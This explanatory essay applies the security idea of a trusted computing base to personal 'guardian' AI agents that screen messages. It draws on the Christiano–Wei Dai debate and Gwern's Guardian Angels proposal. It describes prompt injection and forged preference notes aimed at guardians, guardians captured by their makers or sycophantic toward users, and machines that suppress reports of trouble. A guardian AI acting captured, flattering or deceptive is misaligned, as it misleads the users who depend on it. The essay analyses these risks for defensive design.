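# Guardian AI assistants as a trusted computing base for human belief

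## What a trusted computing base is and how the idea applies to belief

A guardian is a personal AI agent that screens, summarises or counters the content its user sees, so that other people's machines cannot easily manipulate them. Several writers have proposed such agents as a defence against scams, propaganda and persuasive chatbots, and ordinary chatbots can already do some of this. But users come to depend on their guardian, and if it misjudges what it reads or serves somebody else's interests, its user ends up with a distorted picture of the world.

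In computer security, a system's trusted computing base (TCB) is all the parts that its security depends on, so a fault in any of them can defeat that security. The idea developed in the 1970s, when the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Engineers have since worked out in some detail what these parts must be like and why a system should have few of them.

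### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on one machine. Guarding the building was not enough, because a legitimate user could attack the system by writing and running programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions about this threat. Manufacturers had built their operating systems to contain accidents and had never seriously considered that a customer might attack one on purpose. Testing could not show that these systems were secure. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, and a failed attempt would have shown only that that team had found no way in.

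The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might want to use. Picture a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program. Each cell lists what the one may do to the other: read it, write to it, run it, or nothing at all. Whenever a program reaches for something, the monitor looks up the cell and grants or refuses the request. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this work:

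- It must be tamper-proof. An attacker who can alter the checkpoint can switch it off.
- It must run on every access. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates "small enough" with being capable of proof.

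The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which amounts to a crude reference monitor. But programs had to call GCOS to read files, and most of GCOS ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. Treating GCOS itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and attackers had already defeated it in several exercises.

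The current US government catalogue of security controls still repeats the three requirements almost word for word, in the entry that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

### From the monitor to the trusted computing base

*Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), written at the research corporation MITRE, defined the TCB as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The TCB had to be complete, self-protecting and verifiable, which are Anderson's three requirements under other names. Before these, Nibaldi required that the TCB support a well-defined protection policy, a stated rule about who may do what. Because the TCB contains every mechanism that bears on security, proving that it works also proves that the rest of the system cannot break the policy, however badly the rest behaves.

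The US Department of Defense (1985) widened the definition in its evaluation standard, known as the Orange Book. The standard defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. It also allows systems whose designers never isolated a small security core, in which case the TCB may be most of the system.

The TCB includes more than the checkpoint itself. *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) illustrates this with an imaginary office where clerks with different clearances work in separate rooms and files are kept in separate vaults. A guard in the hallway lets clerks take papers only from vaults at or below their own level and deposit papers only in vaults at or above it. The guard is the reference monitor. If someone cuts a door between the Secret and Unclassified rooms, clerks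 can pass papers through it without using the hallway, and the guard can no longer protect the Secret files even if he makes no mistakes. The walls are therefore part of the TCB too.

Rushby argues that the base should be small because its mechanisms have to be correct and people have to be able to see that they are. Both are easier to achieve when the mechanisms are small, simple and in one place. The Department of Defense adds that confidence falls as the code in the base grows, and that a proper TCB lets designers leave everything outside it untrusted. So when a designer moves a function out of the base, a fault in that function can no longer breach the policy. Nibaldi accordingly advises against putting anything in the base that is not strictly about security. As an example of what engineers in this tradition mean by small, *trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (microkerneldude, 2008),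 a blog by a developer of one commercial kernel, gives a security-critical core of as little as 20,000 lines, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a part of a system is "trusted" if its failure can harm you, and "trustworthy" if it will not fail. The word "trusted" misleads most newcomers because in ordinary speech it is praise. In the technical sense, every hotel guest trusts the night porter who holds the master key, whether or not anyone has checked his references.

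*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces how the distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy" eroded. In the 1980s engineers kept "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence of good behaviour. Later an industry group building security chips for personal computers defined "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehaviour. By the older usage such a component is only trusted, yet the group's glossary also refers to the trustworthiness of the platform built on it. Gollmann concludes that a TCB requires trust rather than guaranteeing it. A company that advertises its assistant as "trusted" may be correct only in the sense that the assistant could do a lot of damage if it failed.

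### The guardian and its three jobs

González, Fúster and colleagues, in *Defending Minds, Not Just Machines*, define cognitive security as the protection of human perception, judgement and decision-making from manipulation, overload and engineered uncertainty. A guardian is one way to provide this protection. It does so by screening what reaches the user, summarising what gets through, and countering content with warnings or rebuttals.

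*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, contains an example of each, though it arranges them differently. One sketch is a feed that picks items its user will still be glad to have seen weeks later. Another is an assistant that condenses the considerations behind a decision into a brief. A third warns users when they may be about to do something they could seriously regret, and Forethought calls only this one a "guardian angel". Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2025) proposes a single personal model whose many tasks include screening every message its user receives.

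The Orange Book's closest equivalent to a guardian is the "front-end security filter", a process that applies a stated policy to data arriving from an outside source. A guardian filters data for a person instead of a computer. Like Rushby's guard, the filter is only part of the trusted computing base. Ruth, the example user from here on, depends on the language model that does the reading, the company that trains and updates it, the servers it runs on, the websites it consults and the screen that displays the guardian's verdicts. She also depends on her own settings, because, as the Department of Defense notes, a TCB can enforce a policy correctly only if its administrators enter the right parameters.

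How heavily the user depends on all this varies with what the guardian is allowed to do to a message. An advisory guardian comments on content that the user still sees, while a blocking guardian withholds or rewrites it.

### One message, three guardians

Ruth receives a message from her friend Daniel's account. According to the message, he has made 40 per cent in two months on a new trading platform. It includes a link, and the offer closes on Friday. Daniel may have written the message, or a thief may have taken over his account and used a language model to imitate his style.

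An advisory guardian shows Ruth the whole message, with a note beside it warning that the platform's website is nine days old, no regulator lists the company, and Daniel has never before written to her about money. Ruth can still judge whether the message sounds like Daniel, check the regulator's register herself, and telephone him. If the note is a false positive, a warning about something harmless or true, she still has the message to check it against. But when no note appears, Ruth may assume the guardian has approved the message, and then it has still made the decision for her.

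A summarising guardian puts one line in her evening digest, saying that Daniel recommends an investment that closes on Friday. She can compare that line with what she already knows, or with the original message if the digest links to it and she opens it. The line omits the phrase that Daniel would never have used and the odd spelling in the web address. A better digest might report a probable scam from Daniel's account, which would protect her money but still not show her the evidence for that judgement.

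If a guardian blocks Daniel's message by deleting it, Ruth has nothing to check because she does not know the message existed. A log of withheld messages would give her back some control if she read it and it was complete, but she cannot tell from the log whether it is complete. Rewriting is even harder to catch, because Ruth would read a calmer version under Daniel's name and assume the wording was his.

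Some people already act as blocking guardians for others. Gwern describes trying to reach his great-aunt to borrow her driveway and finding her voicemail full every time he called. She had stopped trusting herself with telephone scams, and her daughter now screened everything. His harmless call was a false positive, and he got past the screening only because he could call the daughter. Daniel needs a similar way around Ruth's guardian if his tip was honest or if his next message asks for help.

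The blocking guardian is always part of Ruth's TCB, but the advisory one is part of it only to the extent that she has stopped checking for herself. That depends on her habits, so her TCB can grow even if the code stays the same.

Even a guardian that only gives advice needs a protected channel to its user. The Orange Book requires its more secure systems to have a "trusted path", a connection between the user and the TCB that other software cannot imitate. If Ruth's guardian prints its notes in the same window and typeface as the messages she receives, the thief can begin his message with a line saying that her guardian has checked it.

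### How a guardian can fail its user

A faulty update, an outage or an ordinary misreading can stop the guardian from doing its job. Its designers have to decide in advance whether messages reach Ruth unchecked during an outage or are blocked. The first choice helps an attacker who wants to get a scam through, and the second helps one who wants to cut her off. If Ruth has stopped checking things in other ways, the guardian is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone defeats the whole system. If millions of people use the same guardian, they all lose its protection at the same time when it fails.

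Someone can also manipulate the guardian while it is running normally. The thief might plant favourable reviews and a fake licence page for it to find. He might also hide a sentence in the message that the model treats as a command, an attack called prompt injection. Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, argues that engineers have made progress on keeping data available and confidential but have never properly solved integrity, the assurance that data are accurate and unaltered. He writes that assistants already work from partial and inaccurate context, with no mechanism for correcting the source of an error. A guardian working this way passes the error on to Ruth, who may find it more believable because it comes from the guardian.

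A guardian can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve its maker, a government or some other party instead of its user. This need not involve a malfunction. Suppose the trading platform is legal but poor value, and pays the guardian's maker for gentle treatment. The guardian will still pass every test its maker runs. Gwern thinks today's chatbots are already aligned with their owners, whose incentives come from advertising and subscriptions. Forethought uses the term "fallen angels" for close relatives of its own designs that constrain or manipulate their users. Miessler, who expects personal AIs to become filters between people and reality, thinks whoever controls someone's AI will have about as much control over the person as over the AI.

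The Anderson panel also worried about an older form of capture. Where a manufacturer maintained the operating system, the panel saw no way to certify that nobody had inserted a "trap door", a hidden way round the controls. It recommended that security-cleared staff write the critical modules in a secure environment. The Air Force could ask for that, but Ruth cannot vet her supplier's employees. The supplier will also know a great deal about her. Schneier expects a good assistant to need a closer view of its user's life than an email provider or a phone has.

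### Where the analogy is weak

A TCB enforces a written policy, and the Orange Book holds that a system can be called secure only with respect to a specific policy. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* similarly says that trust must always be trust for something. The guard in Rushby's office can follow his policy by comparing two labels, but no comparable rule separates legitimate influence on a mind from illegitimate influence. The thief, a charity and Daniel, whose enthusiasm is honest, all appeal to Ruth's feelings and ask for her money. In a 2026 opinion piece, Ginis and Klein call for a joint defence of human minds modelled on joint defences for software. They concede that human cognition, unlike software, has no intended function, which leaves the line between exploitation and persuasion unclear.

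There are partial substitutes. Forethought would judge content by whether the user later endorses having seen it, but admits that people may struggle to assess this. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask that AI agents that shape what people know demonstrate competence, be open to refutation and behave with intellectual virtue. These standards for the agent don't specify what it should do with Daniel's message. Ruth could write narrower rules that software can enforce, for instance that no request for money counts as Daniel's until he has confirmed it by telephone. Such a rule covers only a small part of what anyone means by manipulation.

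Even an exact rule can miss what several items convey together if it checks them one at a time. In Rushby's example, filing clerks fetch folders from the vaults, and a Secret clerk asks the Unclassified vault for its 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. Each request is allowed, but the numbers, read as letters of the alphabet, spell ENIGMA, so the clerk has sent a secret past the guard. In the same way, a guardian that checks each news story for truth would let through a series of accurate stories all chosen to show one group of people at its worst, and Ruth would come away with a false picture of that group.

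A guardian also cannot run on every access. It reads Ruth's messages and perhaps her news, but her colleagues, the radio and the poster at the bus stop reach her directly. These are doors between Rushby's rooms, and nobody would want to close them, because Ruth might also learn through them that her guardian has gone wrong.

Another difference is that a successful attack on belief may never be discovered. Computer intrusions usually are, and engineers then fix the flaw. Ginis and Klein observe that the loss is obvious when money disappears, but that people whose beliefs shift tend to construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the change at all. The investment tip is therefore an easy case, because by the following month Ruth will know whether she still has her savings. If the thief had wanted to change her view of a vaccine or a candidate, she might never find out, and the guardian's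 maker would receive no complaint to learn from. The guardian would then resemble the roots of trust that Gollmann discusses, which are parts whose misbehaviour nobody can detect.

Finally, a large language model is neither small nor verified. Anderson's panel gave up on GCOS at 300,000 instructions, each of which a programmer had written and could explain. A modern model has billions of numerical parameters set by training, and no one can tell from them how it will treat the next message. That leaves testing, which, as Rushby puts it, reveals the presence of flaws and not their absence. The Orange Book did rate systems like this, in which the security function is spread through the whole machine and test results are the only evidence that it works. It placed them in its lower classes and reserved the higher-risk settings for designs that people could analyse. Making the model smaller would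 not be enough to move a guardian into a higher class, because a proof of correctness needs a specification, and nobody has written one for telling honest advice from manipulation.

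## The 2021 exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai on machines that screen messages

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Wei Dai publicly debated whether a guardian could recognise manipulation without a written definition of it. Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thought a guardian could do this if it was about as capable as the attacker's AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubted that this would work for moral questions. He also feared that people might never be able to repair a filter that got such questions wrong.

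### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's position rests on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI with goals nobody wanted uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with the same resources can gain about as much by an analogous strategy. If such AIs controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans controlled the other 99, humanity could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AIs, and expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. (The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used.) The influence has to be flexible, like money in a bank account, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

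The humans in this scenario leave most of the competing to AI systems that work for them, which makes their own minds a target. If Ruth's AI pursues whatever Ruth wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what she wants, without touching its code. In computer security terms, Ruth is part of her own AI's trusted computing base. Christiano also worries that it may be easier to argue people into some values than others. Believers in a simple ideology could then win converts by a method that people with subtler values cannot copy, and the assumption would fail. People could protect themselves by hardly talking to anyone, but he expects many to find that too great a sacrifice. They would need a way to keep talking that does not leave them open to manipulation.

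### How people read their messages in Christiano's world

The exchange began in the comments on a short story Christiano published in 2021. In the story, machines take over industry, finance and defence until humans can judge them only by results, and eventually the machines seize the sensors that report those results. Wei Dai asked why the story's characters had not already gone collectively insane from AI-powered propaganda from nations, factions and individuals. Christiano replied that the story's AI systems were still aligned enough to defend their users, so most people never encountered hostile content.

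When Wei Dai pressed him for details, Christiano described a world in which he ignores messages from strangers because there are far too many of them. In that world, automated systems look at most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each is meant to have, and the recipient then decides whether to read it and how to respond. Before opening Daniel's investment tip, Ruth might learn that the sender wants her to transfer money by Friday without checking the company. This is an advisory guardian whose comment comes before the message instead of beside it. *Risks from AI persuasion* similarly proposes machine-learning systems that separate manipulative from informative content so that individuals can filter what they read.

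Christiano regarded filtering as the smaller part of the defence. Senders would normally have to put down a deposit, or accept legal liability, for effects that the recipient would judge harmful on reflection. This helps even if the guardian catches few attacks or catches them late. If one attack in twenty is exposed and the sender then forfeits a £1,000 deposit, each attempt costs £50 on average, so a scam that brings in less than that per attempt loses money. But somebody has to recognise the harm eventually, and Ginis and Klein observed that people whose beliefs have shifted often never notice.

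Christiano expected the people who are easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future for a while, though they might regain it later through states that still cared about their welfare. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle, and compared it to computer security.

All of this assumes the guardian is loyal, and Christiano's own story gives some reason to doubt it. People in the story train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always produce something frightening. Nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones, and eventually everyone ignores them. Christiano was writing about factories and weapons, but users could start ignoring a guardian that comments on every message in the same way. Other machines in the story have learned to prevent reports of trouble, which is easier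 than preventing trouble. A company that trains its guardian to minimise complaints could get a similar result.

### The parity argument

Christiano's main claim was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose the thief's AI writes many versions of the investment tip, predicts how Ruth would react to each, and sends the one most likely to make her pay. A guardian of similar ability can read that message and make the same prediction. If the message would work for a reason that Ruth would not endorse, such as panic about the deadline, the guardian can warn her.

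The warning would depend on the kind of attack. If the message contains a false claim, or leads Ruth towards a false inference, the guardian explains the error. If it contains a threat, the guardian helps her follow whatever policy on threats she prefers. So the guardian does not need a general definition of manipulation, but it does need to know which of Ruth's reactions she would endorse.

This is a good argument when the attack has a checkable flaw, as scams do. The guardian has less work than the attacker because it assesses only the message that arrives, not the discarded versions. It also may not need to be as capable as the attacker, since later experiments found that weaker models can usefully warn people about stronger ones.

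But equal ability does not guarantee equal performance on messages that an attacker chooses. Wei Dai's imagined attacker tells his AI to persuade the target while keeping the risk of detection low. If Ruth's guardian is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy, test his drafts on it, and send only those that pass. Even if the guardian judges 99 drafts in 100 correctly, Ruth might receive the one it misjudges. Christiano acknowledged that a defender has to guard against attacks from every side, and hoped that deposits and liability would make up for this disadvantage.

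### What an attacker can predict

Christiano also expressed the argument as a simple model. X is the judgment Ruth would reach after some ideal process of deliberation. X' is the judgment she actually reaches after ordinary reading and conversation. Her AI aims to follow X but can observe only X', so it acts on X'', its best estimate of X. An attacker sends Ruth a message that distorts X', hoping to distort X'' as well.

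Suppose Ruth is asked what share of her savings she should put into the trading platform. The thief's message makes people like her answer 20 percentage points higher, whatever the platform is worth. After reading it, Ruth says 25 per cent. An AI that accounts for this effect prevents the thief from steering its estimate. It subtracts the 20 points and arrives at 5 per cent. If the size of the effect varies a lot between people, the AI cannot subtract an exact amount, so it relies less on Ruth's answer and more on its other evidence.

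The general result follows from a property of best estimates, which is that nobody who knows less than the estimator, or only as much, can predict which way the estimate will move. A weather forecaster who expects to raise her estimate of tomorrow's rain this evening should raise it now. Let A stand for everything the attacker knows, and assume that Ruth's AI knows all of A and perhaps more. The value of X'' that the attacker should expect is then

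E[X'' | A] = E[X | A]

where E means the average over everything the attacker is still unsure about. The right-hand side is the attacker's own best estimate of X, and the message does not appear in it. He chose the message using only what he knew, so it carries no further information about X, and sending it does not alter what Ruth would have concluded under ideal conditions. Every message he could send therefore leads to the same expected X''.

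The mathematics is correct, but the assumption is strong, because one of the things the thief knows is that he is a thief. A guardian that cannot tell whether he or Daniel wrote the message has to compromise, so it will subtract too little if the thief wrote it and too much if Daniel did and had a good reason. Christiano also acknowledged that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, that the attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not, and that deferring to a user is quite different from treating her opinions as evidence.

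How far a guardian defers to its user matters a great deal, because the result protects X'' but not X'. Ruth still believes that a quarter of her savings belongs in the platform. Her AI can overrule her and invest 5 per cent, or defer to her and invest 25 per cent, as the thief wanted. To protect her own judgment, the guardian has to warn her before she reads the message or persuade her afterwards, which is also an attempt to influence her. Even an attacker who cannot steer X'' can do damage, because a message that makes Ruth's opinions less informative gives her AI a reason to give them less weight.

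### Ten drafts and one message

Wei Dai was more concerned about slow attacks. An attacker might tell his AI to converse with someone in his name, for years if necessary, until the target adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and starts spreading it to friends. Each message would look like part of a normal conversation. Wei Dai asked how a guardian would distinguish such an attack from a normal conversation, and what it could say to its user.

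Christiano answered with a simplified version of the attack. The attacker's AI generates several messages that a human might plausibly send, and sends whichever pushes the target furthest towards the chosen conclusion. Any of these messages could have come up naturally, but always choosing the strongest adds up to a bad result. Christiano expected a guardian to measure how far each message pushed the target as well as the attacker could, and to notice after a few messages that they pushed too consistently in one direction.

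Suppose someone writing as Daniel wants to convince Ruth that eating meat is wrong. Each message gets a score for how hard it pushes her towards that view, and the scores of natural messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker draws ten natural messages and sends the strongest, its score will be 1.54 on average. One such message is weak evidence of an attack, since about 6 per cent of natural messages score at least that high. If the attacker picks four messages this way, their expected average is still 1.54, but the average of four natural messages has a standard error of only 0.5 (1 divided by the square root of 4). The attacker's expected average is therefore about 3.1 standard errors from zero, and four natural messages would produce an average that extreme only about once in a thousand times.

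A more patient attacker chooses from fewer drafts, so each message pushes less:

| Drafts per message | Average push of the strongest | Messages before the average is 3.1 standard errors from zero | Total push by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 30 | 17 |

If the pushes add up without fading, the gentlest attacker moves Ruth almost three times as far before the guardian has the same evidence against him. The guardian could raise the alarm sooner, but it would then accuse more innocent people. Even if only one in a thousand tests of honest people raises a false alarm, a guardian that tests 200 honest correspondents once each has a nearly one in five chance of accusing at least one.

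The method also works only if the guardian knows what natural messages look like. Suppose the real Daniel has read a lot about farming and sincerely concluded that eating meat is wrong. His honest messages may now average 1.54 on the scale the guardian built from his old ones, and the guardian will see the same pattern as in the attack. Christiano conceded this. A guardian can tell which of two messages pushes harder, but may not be able to tell whether a push is suspicious or the reasonable effect of good arguments, because only the attacker has seen the drafts he rejected. Christiano thought the difficulty could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other humans know and the user and her AI do not, or when the AI is meant to defer to a process that includes those other humans. Those cases include a lot of ordinary conversation, since people often talk to learn what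 they don't know.

### Errors that neither Ruth nor her guardian can find

The guardian can check a trading platform against the regulator's register, but a philosophical argument can be wrong without Ruth or her AI being able to find the flaw. Wei Dai thought that finding such flaws reliably would require a solution to metaphilosophy, which nobody has. Such a solution would explain which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions about philosophical problems. He also thinks these errors can do harm, arguing in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right.

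One might try to train a guardian to judge such arguments. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophy and checking them against one another and against human reasoning kept out of their training. Wei Dai replied that the models might fail on entire classes of problems without anyone noticing, because nobody had yet realised those problems existed. He preferred to work towards understanding philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science, or else to put excellent researchers and philosophers somewhere safe and let them think without time pressure. Neither plan would give Ruth a guardian soon.

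The parity argument does not resolve this objection. The attacker may not know whether eating meat is wrong, only that a certain argument tends to convince people like Ruth. A guardian of equal ability can know that too. It could tell her that the sender probably chose the argument for its effect, but sincere campaigners also choose the arguments that work best. So the guardian can predict how Ruth's opinion will change without knowing whether the change is an improvement. It could still help somewhat by showing her the strongest replies and letting her judge.

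### Filters that punish a change of mind

Wei Dai considered how an automated filter might deal with these slow attacks. Ruth's guardian could model what Daniel would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that someone had taken over his account or manipulated him. But if Daniel changed his mind in a way the model had not predicted, his own AI might warn him that telling Ruth would make her guardian more suspicious and raise his risk of being blocked, now or later. He might then keep quiet. Wei Dai argued that collective moral and philosophical progress would then depend more on what the filters predicted and let through than on people's own reasoning.

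Christiano said this was not what he had in mind. He thought it was better to look directly at a message's effects than to guess whether the speaker was malicious or compromised. That works when a message has an identifiable fault. Ruth's guardian, for example, can correct a false statistic about farming without forming any opinion of Daniel. But to judge a series of messages, the guardian needs a model of the speaker, because it has to know what Daniel would naturally write. Christiano acknowledged that his proposal would look a lot like Wei Dai's filter for attacks of this kind, so the objection still stands for the slow attacks that prompted it.

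### Lock-in

The same suspicion could prevent people from repairing the filter. Suppose Ruth's guardian has come to treat all moral arguments against eating meat as manipulation. Daniel notices and writes to suggest that she change its settings. An attacker would also ask her to weaken her defences, so the guardian flags the message. If it is a blocking guardian, she never sees it. Wei Dai warned that if the models are not good enough early on, the failure could become permanent, because people could no longer work together to improve them. Nobody could tell whether a colleague was trying to improve the models or attack them.

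Proof of identity would not solve this, because a digital signature can show that a proposal came from Daniel but not that he reached his view without manipulation. In an earlier discussion, Wei Dai asked how a browser could determine which people were trustworthy if any of its user's friends and advisers might be corrupted at any time. He also described a form of lock-in that people would choose. They would ask their AI systems to protect them from "value drift", an unwanted change in their values, without being able to tell such drift from philosophical progress.

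Still, a bad filter locks its user in only if it blocks messages or she has stopped reading the ones it flags, and she has no other way to hear the criticism. If Ruth has lunch with Daniel, he could repeat an argument that an AI designed, but he could also tell her his complaint about her guardian. The risk grows if most people use the same few models, because Ruth's other friends would then have guardians with the same blind spot and might never have heard the criticism themselves. Lock-in is therefore mainly an objection to guardians that block messages, and a reason to let users inspect and change a guardian through a channel it does not control.

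### Postponing the argument

Christiano also replied that people need not settle their deepest moral questions during the dangerous period. His story covers only a short time, and he would rather postpone moral deliberation until after the "singularity", the burst of extremely fast technological change that he expects AI to bring. Until then, AI systems would compete on their users' behalf and keep them safe. Ruth would tell her AI not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. Christiano still had two worries. The greater was that people might keep arguing on the internet anyway and tell their AI systems not to protect them from the manipulation that came with it. The other was that communities might not be able to recover their trust in one another afterwards.

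In a separate essay on keeping deliberation apart from competition, Christiano went further towards Wei Dai's position. He wrote that people need one another to reason well, but that the same conversations let them manipulate one another. He did not think AI systems that faithfully served their users would solve this, and he was not sure there was a clean answer. Groups could deliberate separately for a long time, but some might turn hostile in the meantime, making it hard for the others to negotiate with them in good faith. One reader of the essay worried that small, high-trust communities would keep reasoning well but be unable to pass on what they learned to a suspicious world.

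People can reasonably postpone questions such as what humanity should eventually do with the resources of other star systems. But Ruth has to decide this year how to vote and what to eat, and Daniel's arguments about both will mix facts with values. People also can't postpone deciding how a guardian should treat those arguments, because someone has to make a moral judgment about what counts as manipulation before Ruth switches the guardian on.

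## Gwern's Guardian Angels and the assistants now on offer

The writer Gwern Branwen would leave the moral judgment to the user. He proposes a language model that imitates one person closely enough to make most decisions as that person would, and that screens all their messages. In mid-2026 he knew of no company selling anything like it. The guardians people can already use are much narrower, and most are scam detectors in phones.

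### A model of one person

An ordinary chatbot runs on the same numerical parameters, or weights, for every user. If Ruth corrects it, the correction stays in that conversation and doesn't change the weights. Gwern would train a general model on Ruth's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it could predict what she would write, then keep training it as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation.

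The model also has to detect when its predictions of what Ruth would want are unreliable. Gwern suggests training several slightly different copies and comparing their answers. If all of them predict that Ruth would ignore an investment offer, the guardian ignores it. If they disagree, it asks her and trains on her reply so that it need not ask again. He expects many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day, with the model handling more than 99 per cent of decisions alone.

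Learning from a passage takes about twice as much computation as reading it, so a model that does both costs at least three times as much to run as one that only reads, and the extra copies multiply that cost. Gwern tells designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, because he thinks builders who economise too early never solve the hard problems. His first customers would be executives and researchers. He cites an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a $1,000 service would cost about $37 after three years, but until then it would be too expensive for most people who, like his great-aunt, no longer trust themselves to handle scam calls.

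Gwern rates his confidence in the proposal as "possible". He planned to build a prototype in the summer of 2026 by training an existing model with under 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of text, including more than a million of his own chat messages. He would consider it promising if the model could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he was willing to publish. That would test how well the model imitates him, but a model could pass and still fall for a scam, so his claims about security rest on argument alone.

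### Shared values

Gwern argues that a model with its user's values is on the user's side by definition. He would keep the maker's terms of service and ethical rules out of it, so that everything in the model that steers Ruth came from her. If this worked, it would be a good defence against capture, since the trading platform could not buy gentle treatment from a model that acted only in her interests. But Ruth would still have to rely on the company that trains the model to put nothing else in it.

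Readers who discussed the proposal online doubted that a copy of someone's preferences would be that person's ally. Many preferences refer to whoever holds them. Ruth wants to control her own savings and make the final decisions about how she lives. A model that learns by imitating her may learn to want to make the final decisions itself. One of these readers also noted that Gwern wants the model to produce what its user would produce, only better. Gwern does not explain how to make a copy of a person more capable without corrupting its values or loyalty, and this reader thought that doing so would solve most of the AI alignment problem.

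A person's own desires can also conflict. One reader asked whether the guardian should help a woman addicted to online sports betting find better odds or help her stop. Someone losing their faith might want help staying in it this year and leaving it the next. Gwern would have the guardian ask the user when it faces hard questions about values. But the bettor will probably answer differently at midnight, after a loss, than at breakfast, and the model trains on whichever answer it gets. The timing of its questions would then help determine whether it blocks betting advertisements.

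Another reader reported that when he tried to train models to match his own behaviour, they always came out biased and sycophantic. This is one person's informal experience, but the training method gives some reason to expect it. Training rewards the model for predicting what Ruth would say, not for noticing when she is wrong. Such a guardian might flag an article that challenged her opinions and let through a misleading one that agreed with them.

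### A fixed identity

Gwern's second argument is that the chatbot's role makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. A chatbot has to be helpful to anyone, for any purpose, so even a request to email passwords to Russia might be legitimate for some user. A model with Ruth's identity trained into its weights would have no reason to comply. It would treat the request as data, much as Ruth treats a phishing email as something a stranger wrote. Gwern speculates that this would make attacks much harder.

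It would probably stop crude attacks. But one critic replied that any trained personality is a thin layer over a model whose basic tendency is to continue a text in the same vein. Attackers would adapt to the new character and might send what looked like more information about Ruth's personality, or offer the model a better method for reflecting on her preferences. A guardian that ignores strangers' orders could still accept a forged note saying that Ruth has always been happy to take investment tips from Daniel.

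Continual training could make such a forgery more harmful. Gwern complains that an attack that works on a frozen chatbot can be repeated indefinitely, because the chatbot never learns from it. His guardian would learn from a log that contains both Ruth's own words and documents it has taken in. If the forged note entered the log as hers, the next round of training would build it into the weights, and it would keep affecting decisions after the original message was gone. New entries are added to the log without overwriting old ones, so once somebody noticed the problem, an engineer could find the note and retrain the model without it.

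### Upgrades and hosting

Gwern expects to periodically move each guardian to a newer underlying model and retrain it from the log. He thinks these upgrades, and an advantage he believes defenders have, would let guardians keep pace with attackers. He estimates that models anyone can download have trailed the best ones by 6 to 12 months. A guardian that went a year without an upgrade might therefore face attackers with free tools as good as its own. One reader thought personal models were very unlikely to keep up.

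Each upgrade also replaces the largest component of Ruth's trusted computing base. The new model might imitate her emails perfectly and still respond differently from the old one to a scam that neither has seen. Gwern rejects public benchmarks for guardians because he thinks only the user can judge whether a model understands her. He may be right about imitation, but Ruth cannot judge how well a model resists scams by looking at messages that have already fooled her.

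He also calls local models, which run on the user's own equipment, a particularly dangerous temptation. Thieves and relatives can get at a home computer, houses lose power and internet access, and most people do not want to maintain a server. Ordinary cloud services can expose users' data. Under a US legal rule called the third-party doctrine, people lose most of their privacy rights in data they hand to a company, and hackers have obtained such data with forged legal requests. Gwern prefers a dedicated, tamper-proof server in a data centre. Ruth would connect over an encrypted link and use attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a remote computer is running, to check that nobody had altered the software. The operator could not hand over her data.

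A reader objected that an attacker could remove everyone's defences by shutting down the servers, or turn the defences against their users by breaking in. Others hoped that sealed hardware and competition between providers would make the cloud safe enough. Sealed hardware can keep a dishonest operator out, but it doesn't protect users from a badly trained model.

Another reader pointed out that a full digital copy of someone would also be an extremely valuable target for attackers, because it needs the person's documents and passwords as well as their opinions. He proposed "partials", agents that each have only the information and authority for one job. Ruth's shopping agent could not accept a legal settlement, and the agent that read her messages would not have her bank password. This is close to Nibaldi's advice to keep the trusted base small. Partials would sacrifice some of what Gwern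 wants, because a model that knows only part of Ruth's life will imitate her less well.

### Would the copy fall for the same scams?

Gwern's proposal began with doubts about himself. He already struggles to spot simple AI-written text, and he wonders whether in a few years he will be as easy to cheat as an old person with declining faculties. A faithful copy of him might be just as easy to cheat.

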